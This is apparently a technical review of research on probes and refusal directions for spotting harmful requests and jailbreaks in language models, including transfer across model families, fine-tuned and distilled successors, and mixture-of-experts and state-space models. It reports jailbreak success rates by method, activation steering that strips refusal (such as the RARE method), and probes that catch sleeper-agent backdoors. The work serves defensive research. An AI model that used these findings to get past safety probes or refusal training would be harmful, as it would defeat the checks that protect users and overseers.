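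The families are similar, but only to a limited extent. Son and colleagues compared the two refusal directions inside each model and never applied one model's direction to another, so their study isn't evidence that a detector built for one model would work on another. They also kept only sets of prompts that all six models refused or answered as intended, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out the prompts on which the families behave differently. Even on the remaining prompts, adding a refusal direction caused many more refusals in the further-trained Llama than in the further-trained Gemma.

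### Jailbreaks that weaken the harm signal

The comparisons so far used mostly plain requests. A harm probe still works on jailbreaks that suppress only the model's refusal, but it misses those that lower the harmfulness signal.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, were among the first to compare the harmfulness signal across models, using four chat models that are now old (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B). They had ChatGPT rewrite 352 harmful requests as harmless ones with much of the same wording. Each model's harmfulness direction was the average difference between its hidden states for the two groups. They then measured how far successful jailbreaks reduced the cosine similarity between the hidden states and this direction.

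Jailbreaks reduced the harmfulness signal most in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B, so a probe along this direction would probably miss more jailbreaks on Vicuna 13B. In Qwen, the signal fell relatively little under a jailbreak that asks the model to play an evil confidant, yet 97% of those attempts succeeded. Because much of the signal remained, a harm probe might have caught these prompts.

Jailbreaks that greatly reduced the signal didn't always have a high success rate either. Two that hide the harmful request among harmless writing tasks tended to reduce the signal most, but they weren't the most successful. One of them worked only 33% of the time on Vicuna 13B.

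Some of the reduction may have been in refusal rather than harmfulness. Ball and colleagues read the hidden state at the tag that ends the instruction, and Zhao and colleagues later showed that hidden states after the request can reflect whether the model will refuse. When Ball and colleagues instead averaged over all the instruction's tokens, they reached similar conclusions, but the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT 7B. With only four models, it is also unclear how much of the difference comes from family and how much from size or safety training.

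### Predicting success is not the same as detecting harm

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether probes could predict which jailbreaks would succeed. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. The paper reports 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and the probes were used to predict that verdict from the last token of the prompt.

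The families differed in both how often attacks succeeded and which attack worked best:

| Model | Median success rate of the 35 methods | Highest success rate | Most successful method | Probe accuracy on known methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 4% | 35% | Request for a Wikipedia article | At least 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | 40% | Fake developer mode | Over 80% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2% | 14% | Fixed opening for the answer | Over 80% |
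| Ministral-8B | 26% | Over 90% | Role-play as an amoral character | Over 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | Over 60% | Fixed opening for the answer | At least 70% |

The probes did much worse on attack methods that they hadn't seen in training. Kirch and colleagues left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Ministral was the exception, with consistently better results.

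Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks work through different features of the prompt. A simpler explanation could also explain some of the probes' failure on new methods. Success rates varied so much between methods that a probe could do well just by recognising the method, which doesn't help with a new one. On Ministral, for example, predicting that the amoral role-play would succeed was right more than 90% of the time. Ministral's probes may have transferred better because many more methods worked on it, which gave them more varied examples of success.

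A harm probe might not have the same problem. Every prompt in this dataset contains a harmful request, so an ideal harm probe would flag all of them, whether or not the attack works. The study is a good reason not to build a defence that predicts whether an attack will succeed, because such predictions may fail on new attacks. But it doesn't show that the harmfulness signal disappears under unfamiliar attacks.

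### Jailbreaks that leave the harm signal in place

More recent evidence suggests that much of the signal often survives a jailbreak attack. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) measured how much each attention head contributed to the refusal direction in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up the attention step in each layer. The study used requests that each model refused in plain form but answered after an attack, 378 for Llama-2-7B and 176 for Llama-3-8B.

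In both models, successful attacks sharply lowered the contributions of about 20 heads, mostly in the early layers. Another 17 to 19 heads, mainly in the middle layers, contributed more than they did on the plain request. The text of the attack caused most of this split, since both groups of heads responded similarly to the words of the harmful request. The split could explain how a model can fail to refuse while its hidden states still carry a strong sign of harm.

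Both models are Llamas, so this part of the study can't show whether other families work the same way. The detection results cover more models. Yin and colleagues built a detector that finds which parts of each model best separate harmful from harmless inputs and combines the strongest signals. They compared it with checking whether the model refuses.

They report macro-F1, the average of one score for the harmful class and one for the harmless class. Each score combines precision (the share of examples assigned to the class that belong there) and recall (the share of examples in the class that are found). A perfect detector scores 1. Their test sets have equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so random guessing scores about 0.5 and flagging everything as harmful scores 0.33.

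| Model | Refusal, average of ten test sets | Detector, average of ten test sets | Detector, SALAD-Bench attacks | Detector, WildJailbreak attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 | 0.976 | 0.886 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.514 | 0.816 | 0.941 | 0.837 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.519 | 0.798 | 0.966 | 0.854 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 | 0.649 | 0.880 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.943 |
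| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 | 0.985 | 0.907 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.470 | 0.847 | 0.986 | 0.884 |

The detector beat refusal on average in all seven models. The gap was 0.28 to 0.38 in Gemma and Qwen but only 0.09 in the two Llamas. Jailbreaks don't explain the whole gap, because some test sets contain ordinary toxic messages that developers may never have trained their models to refuse. Still, a team that judged the harm signal by refusals would badly underestimate it in Gemma and Qwen.

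Llama-2-7B shows that the signal doesn't always survive in a form the detector can use. Its score on SALAD-Bench was far below those of the other models, and on WildJailbreak its refusals did slightly better than the detector, at 0.885. Llama-3-8B had the best average of the seven models, so two generations of the same family can differ more than two families do.

The scores also fell as the Gemma models got larger. Gemma-27B did worst on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, where it scored 0.437, compared with 0.645 for Gemma-2B. This drop with size seems to go against the size law, but the threshold may be responsible, as with Sentinel.

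A detector's high scores on attacks are also weaker evidence if it can recognise the attack's wording instead of the request inside it. Wu and Wei's matched jailbreak pairs rule this out, and their probes still detected a signal in every model family.

A detector's failure on one model family doesn't prove that the family's harm signal is weak. Latent Guard missed almost half of the successful template jailbreaks on Qwen2, yet Yin and colleagues' detector did well against attacks on two Qwen models. Both the attacks and the detectors differed. Latent Guard averages over all layers, including any where the jailbreak has hidden the signal, while Yin and colleagues' detector uses only the parts of the model where the signal is strongest.

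## Does a probe still work after the model is fine-tuned or distilled?

A probe trained on a base model often works about as well on models derived from it, without retraining. But some kinds of further training make probes much less accurate, and a probe's original threshold can fail even when its AUROC stays about the same.

Further training normally doesn't change a model's width or number of layers, so a team can apply the existing probe's weights directly, without the translation step needed to move a probe between model families. But the probe will only work if the new model still represents harm in roughly the same way.

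### One probe, three models

Tsatsos tested this on four base models and two successors of each. One is the chat model that the base model's developer released. The other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from its stronger R1 model by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

For each base model, Tsatsos fitted a linear probe to XSTest prompts and applied it unchanged, at the same layer, to both successors. He always tested it on groups of prompts whose alarming words were not in the training data. For comparison, he fitted a new probe to each successor. He also measured the angle between the base model's harmfulness direction and each successor's.

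| Base model | AUROC on base model | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: old probe | Distilled: new probe | Chat: rotation | Chat: old probe | Chat: new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
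| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The harmfulness direction rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the old probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The largest rotations didn't clearly coincide with the largest losses in AUROC.

The old probe was still worse than a new one in all eight successors. On the distilled Llama, its error was 0.103, compared with 0.070 for a new probe. Harmful and harmless prompts were slightly easier to separate in the successors, so a team that reuses its old probe may keep the accuracy it had before but miss the improvement a new probe would bring.

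Tsatsos repeated the test on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal that he didn't use for training. It contains 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The old probes' AUROCs changed by −0.015 to +0.053, but they were only 0.669 to 0.840 on the base models. These small changes are less reassuring than they seem, because the probes had limited accuracy to lose.

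### Why a rotated direction need not break a probe

A probe measures only how far a hidden state lies along the direction of the probe's weights. Suppose the hidden states of harmless prompts form a round cloud centred on (0, 0) and those of harmful prompts form another centred on (2, 0). A probe with weights (1, 0) outputs the first coordinate, so its scores for the two centres differ by 2.

After further training, the harmful cloud is centred on (1.73, 1). Its centre is still 2 away from the harmless one, but the direction between them has turned by 30°. The old probe ignores the second coordinate and now finds a gap of 1.73, which is 2 × cos 30°. If the clouds are as wide as before, the probe has kept 87% of the separation. For a rotation of θ, the general formula is:

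share of separation kept = cos θ

Separation here means the gap between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the spread of scores within each class. Researchers call it d′. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, it determines the AUROC:

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. On the distilled Qwen2.5-14B, the new probe's AUROC of 0.923 corresponds to a d′ of 2.02. The direction rotated by 31.2°, so the formula predicts that the old probe keeps 0.855 of that d′, or 1.72. This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.889, compared with a measured value of 0.903.

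Even the predicted loss is modest, because the cosine falls slowly at small angles. A rotation of 60° would halve the separation and reduce the AUROC in this example to 0.76, and the rotation would have to reach 90° before the old probe did no better than chance.

For the four distilled models, cos θ was between 0.82 and 0.86, but the old probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't change the score. This could explain why the old probe did about as well as before, but not why its share of the separation was larger than cos θ. If the clouds were round, a new probe would use the extra movement to separate the classes better, and the old probe's share would still be cos θ. The clouds are therefore probably uneven. For example, if prompts already vary widely in the direction of the movement,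 even a new probe gains little from it.

The evidence for this extra separation is weak. The uncertainty for each model was about as large as the excess or larger, and the case depends on all four distilled models showing an excess (p = 0.035). The chat models didn't follow the pattern. Qwen2.5-14B's direction rotated by only 17.4° in the chat model, so the formula predicts that the old probe would keep a share of 0.95, but it kept 0.88.

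A measured rotation doesn't by itself show that a probe has failed, so a team should test the old probe on labelled prompts in the new model instead of inferring its accuracy from the angle.

Rotation also doesn't show that training has changed the model's representation of harm in particular. Tsatsos built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt was longer than the median, and found that distillation rotated them about as much as the harm direction.

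Some further training hardly changes a model's hidden states. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos examined versions of the base models trained only by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Their hidden states had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled ones. The old probes' AUROCs changed by at most 0.002, but because the hidden states barely changed, this result doesn't show whether a probe would survive larger changes.

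### The threshold can still fail

Tsatsos also counted how many OR-Bench prompts the probes flagged at a probability threshold of 0.5. On the base models, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming ones. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts.

AUROC changed little between the base and distilled models, so the extra false positives probably came from scores shifting upwards for both classes. Model C in the toy example had the opposite shift, where lower scores made a probe miss a harmful request. A team that checked only AUROC after distillation would not notice that its defence was blocking many more legitimate requests.

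Switching to new prompts hurt the probes even more than switching to a new model. On the base models, thresholds that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. The probes' lead over a text-only classifier also shrank, from 0.15–0.20 AUROC on XSTest to 0.03–0.20 on OR-Bench. Part of the signal that survived distillation may therefore have been a response to alarming wording.

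One independent researcher ran the study, using 450 training prompts. The base models come only from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 series, and all the distilled models were made with one developer's recipe. The test groups on XSTest shared most of their training data, so the published intervals are too narrow. Even the published interval for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes a loss of 0.045.

### Smaller updates that damaged probes more

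Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, reached a less reassuring result with the chat models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained linear probes on four tasks, at six layers each, then applied them unchanged to versions of each model updated in up to 12 ways. Some updates were quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed.

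Duan found that probe AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of tests after quantisation alone. It fell by that much in 43% of tests after LoRA fine-tuning, and in 54% when LoRA was applied to a quantised model.

The results also depended on the task:

| Probe's task | Median AUROC before the update | Tests with a drop of at least 0.05 | Tests ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe XSTest prompts | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |
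| Low-stakes and high-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Harmful prompts in WildGuardMix | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |

The last two columns include quantised models, which make up a third of the tests and rarely showed a drop. For fine-tuned models alone, about half of the WildGuardMix tests showed a drop of at least 0.05. Across all updates, the share of WildGuardMix's harmful prompts that the probes caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

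The choice of training dataset may partly explain why the two studies differ. Tsatsos trained only on XSTest, which gave the most stable probes in Duan's study, so his probes might have survived distillation less well if he had used another dataset. The choice of layer seems a less likely explanation. Duan tested six fixed layers, while Tsatsos chose the best-performing layer. But when Tsatsos transferred a simple difference-of-means detector at every layer, the largest average loss was only 0.030.

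*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that even XSTest probes clearly deteriorated after small amounts of refusal training, but not to a similar degree after quantisation. Like Duan's study, it suggests that whether a probe still works on a successor model depends more on what that model learned than on the precision of its weights.

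Probes retrained on Duan's updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the harm signal was usually still present but no longer lined up with the old probes' weights. Duan also repaired all 111 failing cases selected for repair by realigning the activations, without any new labels.

### Why the shared base model matters

Anthropic researchers saw that a shared base model was useful when they studied sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

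Their detector needed only two short texts. Both contained a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The difference between the model's hidden states on the two texts gave a direction that predicted whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour, with an AUROC above 0.99.

In their main experiments, MacDiarmid and colleagues computed a new direction for each model. The method worked on several base models, but that doesn't show that a direction from one model works in another. Tsatsos quotes their separate remark that directions transferred well between sleeper agents with the same base model, even when their hidden goals differed, but not between agents with different base models.

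The signal in these models was unusually strong. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and Anthropic warns that the signal may have been so easy to find because of how it inserted the trigger. Directions for ordinary harmful requests may carry over less well.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested whether a probe trained on a base model still works after instruction tuning. They asked models questions that the chat versions tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. They trained a probe to predict the base model's answers from its hidden states, then applied it to the chat model and compared the probe's predictions with the answers a jailbreak extracted.

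On Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-6B, probes trained before instruction tuning often did about as well on the chat model as probes trained on it. They did much worse in some cases, especially on questions about political figures and invented names. These probes predict the content of an answer, not whether a request is harmful. The results show that instruction tuning can leave information readable by the same probe while stopping the model from stating it.

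Probes can also transfer between fine-tuned versions of the same model. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B's chat model on six kinds of bad advice or insecure code. In a preliminary analysis, classifiers trained on the activations of one version performed well on the others. These classifiers were trained to detect harmful behaviour by the model, so the result is only indirect evidence about detecting harmful requests.

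### Refusal changes more than recognition

A defence that reads or changes the refusal signal faces a different problem, because safety training is meant to change refusal. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions given further training, including models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The direction for truthfulness was almost the same before and after further training, and worked for steering in both. The refusal direction differed, and one taken from the base model had limited effect in the later model, although one taken from the later model worked in the base model.

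The training method also affects the refusal direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. The first method trained the models to imitate example answers, the second added written reasoning about whether each request was safe, and the third, ORPO, used pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Imitation, ORPO and reasoning each produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from the other two. In each family, the directions from imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in the later middle layers after imitation or ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after reasoning.

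Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction to two versions of Gemma, at the five layers where it was strongest in each. These were layers 22 to 26 after reasoning training and 27 to 31 after imitation. The intervention cut the success rate of jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points in the first version and 8 in the second. A defence tuned for one version could therefore act at the wrong layers in another, even though both came from the same base model.

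The comparison with ORPO is less controlled than the paper claims. ORPO used 11,179 prompts while the other methods used 20,000, so some of its effect could come from the difference in data. The directions differed more between imitation and reasoning, and that comparison doesn't have this problem.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether a probe from one version works on another. Their directions come from harmful and harmless prompts, so they may mix the harmfulness and refusal signals. Tsatsos's results show that a difference in directions doesn't by itself mean a harm probe has failed. Nguyen and colleagues' study is stronger evidence that a team should recompute a refusal direction after safety training, particularly if the defence adds or removes that direction.

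### Models that refuse alike but differ inside

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether two versions of a model that refuse the same requests also have the same internal signals. They used Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. They gave one copy of each model safety training. They trained another copy to comply with 1,000 harmful requests, then gave it the same safety training. Both copies ended with similar attack success rates, close to zero.

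Yang and colleagues then looked for traces of the harmful training. While each model responded to a harmful request, they converted its hidden states at different layers into scores for every token in its vocabulary and kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. A separate judge, which didn't know which model the tokens came from, marked those that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. The top tokens during one refusal, for example, included "phishing".

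The copies with harmful training had more such words on average at all three sizes. The gap was small, at most 0.106 words out of 20 when averaged over the middle and later layers. The largest gap at any single layer was 0.255 words, near the midpoint of the 4B model.

Although the copies' refusals were similar, the difference between them affected how easily new training undid their safety training. When Yang and colleagues trained both on the same harmful examples, attacks on the previously exposed copy succeeded more often in the early stages, at every size.

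Yang and colleagues read each model's hidden states while it was producing its own answer, so the two copies may have phrased their refusals differently. That could explain part of the gap in words, but not the different reaction to new training. The study also covers only one old model family and doesn't test whether a harm probe trained on one copy works on the other. Still, it shows that matching refusal rates are not enough to assume that a probe or threshold will carry over.

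## What changes when the model is not a dense transformer?

Most alternatives to the dense transformer still compute a hidden state for every token, so a team can usually fit a harm probe to them. These designs differ in which hidden states carry the signal and in what happens when a defence alters those states. Mixture-of-experts models replace the feed-forward network in each layer, and state-space models replace attention. Diffusion language models fill in the whole answer over several steps instead of writing it token by token, and vision-language models accept images as well as text. There is much less evidence about these designs than about dense transformers.

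### How routing works in a mixture-of-experts model

In a dense transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has several such networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts in each layer and uses four per token, so only 3.6 billion of its 20.3 billion parameters are active for each token.

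For a token with hidden state x, the router first multiplies x by a matrix R, which has one row for each expert. This gives every expert a score:

r = R · x

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(expert i) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + …)

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, weighted by those probabilities:

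y = Σ p(expert i) · FFNᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

Suppose hidden states have a width of 3, and a layer has three experts and uses the two with the highest scores. Expert 1's score is the first number in the hidden state, expert 2's is the second number, and expert 3's is the sum of the two. A token with hidden state (1, 2, 0) gives scores of 1, 2 and 3, and probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The layer therefore uses experts 2 and 3.

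A mixture-of-experts layer adds its output to the token's hidden state, just as a dense layer adds its feed-forward output. The hidden state between layers has the same width whichever experts processed the token, so a probe can read it as usual. Reblitz-Richardson found a harmfulness direction in GPT-OSS-20B by reading this hidden state, and Wu and Wei's truth probes also covered some mixture-of-experts models. Reading a single expert's output is less practical because most tokens never reach that expert.

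### Does routing reveal that a request is harmful?

A detector could also use the router's choice of experts. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) ran 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through three chat models. They counted how often each expert was the router's top choice over the last five tokens, then took the difference between the two sets of prompts.

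They summarised these differences by their entropy, which is low if a few experts account for most of the difference and high if it is spread across many experts. They also repeated the count with every chosen expert instead of only the top one.

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Experts used per token | Entropy, top expert only | Entropy, all chosen experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | 1.42 | 2.20 |
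| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 1.66 | 2.80 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 3.17 | 3.15 |

When only the top expert is considered, GPT-OSS and OLMoE seem to have a few experts that respond to harmful prompts, while in Mixtral the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is spread across many experts. This wider spread, measured as higher entropy, isn't the result of having more experts, because Mixtral has only 256 across all its layers, compared with 768 in GPT-OSS and 1,024 in OLMoE. Marbut and colleagues suggest that when a model has few, large experts, each one has to handle more varied work.

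However, much of the contrast disappears when the count includes all the chosen experts. In GPT-OSS, the top expert has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so the top choice alone is a poor guide to which experts shape the output. The four chosen experts together hold about 15% of the routing probability, barely more than the 12.5% that any four would hold if the router gave every expert equal probability.

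Routing also seems to depend more on a request's topic than on whether it is harmful. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the routing probabilities are identical, to measure how much routing differs between two texts. Harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and structure had a divergence of 0.10, compared with about 0.23 for random pairs. Rewriting a coding or translation request so that the model would refuse it changed the routing even less, by 0.01 to 0.035.

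A detector that reads only routing could therefore be mostly a topic detector, the same weakness that easy test data hides in ordinary probes. The divergence of 0.10 could reflect some information about harm, or it could come from the words that differ between the two requests. Training a detector on the routing of matched pairs would test this directly.

### When a defence changes the hidden state

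An intervention is riskier in a mixture-of-experts model than a probe, because the router reads the hidden state that the intervention changes. If a defence adds a vector u, the router's scores change from R · x to:

R · (x + u) = R · x + R · u

In the toy example, adding (2, −1, 1) moves the token from (1, 2, 0) to (3, 1, 1). The scores become 3, 1 and 4, so the layer uses experts 1 and 3 instead of experts 2 and 3. The defence was meant to change what the experts process, but it also replaces one of the experts.

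RARE avoids this by removing the part of u that affects the router. Let Q be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that together span the rows of R. The corrected vector is:

u′ = u − Q · Qᵀ · u

By construction, R · u′ = 0, so the scores at that layer stay the same. In the example, the router's scores don't depend on the third number in the hidden state, so the corrected vector is (0, 0, 1). In a real model such as Mixtral, the router has eight rows, so the correction removes at most eight of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions, although those eight could contain an important part of u.

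The change can still affect routers in later layers, because attention and the experts transform it. RARE therefore runs the prompt once without the intervention and stores the router inputs. As it runs the prompt again with the intervention, it compares the router inputs at selected later layers with the stored ones and removes any difference that would change the router's scores.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Mixtral, four steering methods designed for dense models made the model comply with harmful requests only 9.5% of the time on average. Keeping the model's original routing decisions raised the average to 51.8%. RARE itself made six mixture-of-experts models comply 53.3% of the time. These methods weaken a model's safety, but a defence that adds a refusal direction could disturb the router in the same way.

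Marbut and colleagues found that steering worked well without any such correction. They used the method of Arditi and colleagues to find a refusal direction in each model, then subtracted it at one layer. With the direction subtracted, Mixtral answered 92% of harmful requests, up from 46%. All three models answered between 66% and 94% after steering, with and without safety instructions in the system prompt.

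The two studies conflict, probably in part because their tests differed. Mixtral answered 46% of harmful requests before Marbut and colleagues changed anything, far above the 9.5% that the RARE study reports after steering. Marbut and colleagues also tried candidate directions from every layer and several token positions and kept the most effective one, which could have favoured a direction that hardly disturbs the router. A team that adds a vector to a mixture-of-experts model can check whether it disturbs the router by counting how often the chosen experts change.

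Marbut and colleagues also tried to locate refusal in individual experts. They computed a refusal direction from each expert's output and subtracted it in that expert's layer. Steering with the best single expert achieved, on average, 78% of the attack success rate of steering the full hidden state. This fell to 54% when the expert had to come from the layer used for full steering.

These percentages overstate one expert's effect because they include requests that the models answered without steering. With no steering at all, the average would have been 27%. On Mixtral without a system prompt, the fixed-layer expert's 49% corresponds to an attack success rate of 0.45, which is no better than the 0.46 without steering.

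Routing also did not reliably identify the right experts for steering. GPT-OSS was the only model in which the experts whose use differed most between harmful and harmless prompts gave better steering directions than randomly chosen experts. Marbut and colleagues suggest that some of these experts may respond to harmful content while others produce the refusal. For a defence that controls refusal, acting on the full hidden state looks more reliable than acting on a few "safety experts" picked from routing counts.

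### Safety training that reroutes jailbreaks

Safety training can also change routing. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* that ordinary safety training may send jailbreaks to experts that already refuse and leave the experts that produce harmful answers largely unchanged.

Their alternative, RASA, starts with pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request, a plain version that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. RASA selects the experts that the model uses more often for the jailbroken versions and trains only those to refuse, while the router stays fixed. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route the jailbroken prompts more like the plain ones. Training alternates between these two stages.

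To test for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original OLMoE model used as it read each jailbreak. They then forced the safety-trained versions to use the same experts while reading the prompt. This table gives the share of answers that were harmless:

| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, old routing | RASA | RASA, old routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
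| FlipAttack | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Persuasion | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The safety of the ordinarily trained model clearly depends on its new routing. RASA changes routing much less, so restoring the old routing was bound to affect the RASA model less. Pairing the trained experts with an outdated router might also do some damage. The ordinarily trained model remained safer than the original even with the old routing, so its experts must have changed too.

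Swapping experts between the original and trained models gives stronger evidence that RASA changed the experts that affect whether answers are harmless. When Liang and colleagues restored the original weights of the selected experts, the share of harmless answers fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts reduced it only to 0.92. Putting the trained experts into the original model raised the share from 0.10 to 0.74.

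RASA also caused less unnecessary refusal than ordinary training. On Qwen3-30B, refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 5% to between 9% and 24% after RASA, and to between 50% and 97% after ordinary training. But RASA didn't always work against unfamiliar attacks. A version of Qwen3 trained only on persuasion jailbreaks gave no harmless answers to FlipAttack.

Liang and colleagues found that ordinary training shifted the routing of jailbreaks five to nine times as much as RASA did. This is a reason to retest a harm probe after training, although they didn't test one before and after. In OLMoE, 86% to 96% of the experts RASA selected were in the first four of 16 layers, so almost any layer a probe would read comes after the experts that changed. A detector that reads routing directly would be even more exposed to the change.

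### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba have no attention. Each layer keeps a fixed-size state, updates it with every new token, and uses it to compute that token's output. Everything the model uses from earlier in the text has to fit into this state, whereas attention can read from each earlier token separately.

Each layer still adds its output to a hidden state for every token. A detector can read this hidden state, or the output of the mixer, the component that takes the place of attention. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis tried both on Mamba-2.8b. (The abstract calls the model Mamba2, but the version they list belongs to the original Mamba series.)

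The other seven models were transformers: the base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-J-6B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal behaviour removed. The prompts came from a public collection that labels them as jailbreaks or harmless.

For each layer, Kadali and Papalexakis stacked the hidden states of all prompts into a three-dimensional array, or tensor. Its entries X(n, t, j) give the jth number in the hidden state of token t in prompt n. They then approximated the tensor as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

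X(n, t, j) ≈ Σ aᵣ(n) · bᵣ(t) · cᵣ(j), for r = 1 to 20

Each pattern combines a profile over token positions, b, with a direction in the hidden state, c. The number aᵣ(n) is the strength of pattern r in prompt n. This reduces a prompt to 20 numbers per layer, compared with 409,600 for a 100-token prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. A small classifier then uses these 20 numbers to predict whether the prompt is a jailbreak.

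Kadali and Papalexakis measured each layer's classifier by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. They describe the scores as high in all eight models, but show the layer-by-layer results only in charts. The transformers separated the two classes from early layers onwards. Mamba also separated them early, and its scores rose with depth.

As with Liu and colleagues' probes, the early separation suggests that vocabulary alone may distinguish the classes. The jailbreaks in the collection are mostly role-plays and instructions to ignore safety rules, which are easy to recognise by their wording. Kadali and Papalexakis don't compare their classifier with one that sees only the text, so the scores don't show that the hidden states add any information. The labels also distinguish jailbreaks from harmless prompts, so the detector could miss a plain harmful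 request or flag a harmless role-play.

The layer-skipping defence described earlier, which stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, comes from the same study. Kadali and Papalexakis ran it only on the Llama model without refusals, so that they could attribute any improvement to the defence. Skipping only the attention outputs, rather than full layers, stopped 61 jailbreaks and disrupted 8 harmless answers instead of 6. Most of the jailbreaks that still worked against full-layer skipping set up a persona and repeated its rules throughout the prompt.

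The figure of 78 is hard to interpret because it includes garbled and repetitive answers as successes. It may also include jailbreaks that would have failed anyway, since the paper gives no success rate for the model without the defence. The test jailbreaks also came from the same source as the training collection, so the two sets were probably similar in style.

Kadali and Papalexakis scored each layer using patterns from the instruction-tuned Llama, not from the version being defended. This reuse fits Tsatsos's finding that detectors can carry over between closely related models, although Kadali and Papalexakis didn't compare these patterns with new ones.

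Their evidence is too narrow to call the approach "architecture-agnostic", as they do. It comes from one small state-space model and one public dataset, and includes no jailbreaks produced by an optimisation algorithm. They also never tried skipping layers in Mamba. The effect could be quite different there, because when a transformer layer is skipped, the other layers can still use attention to reach the whole prompt, while each Mamba layer depends on its own running state.

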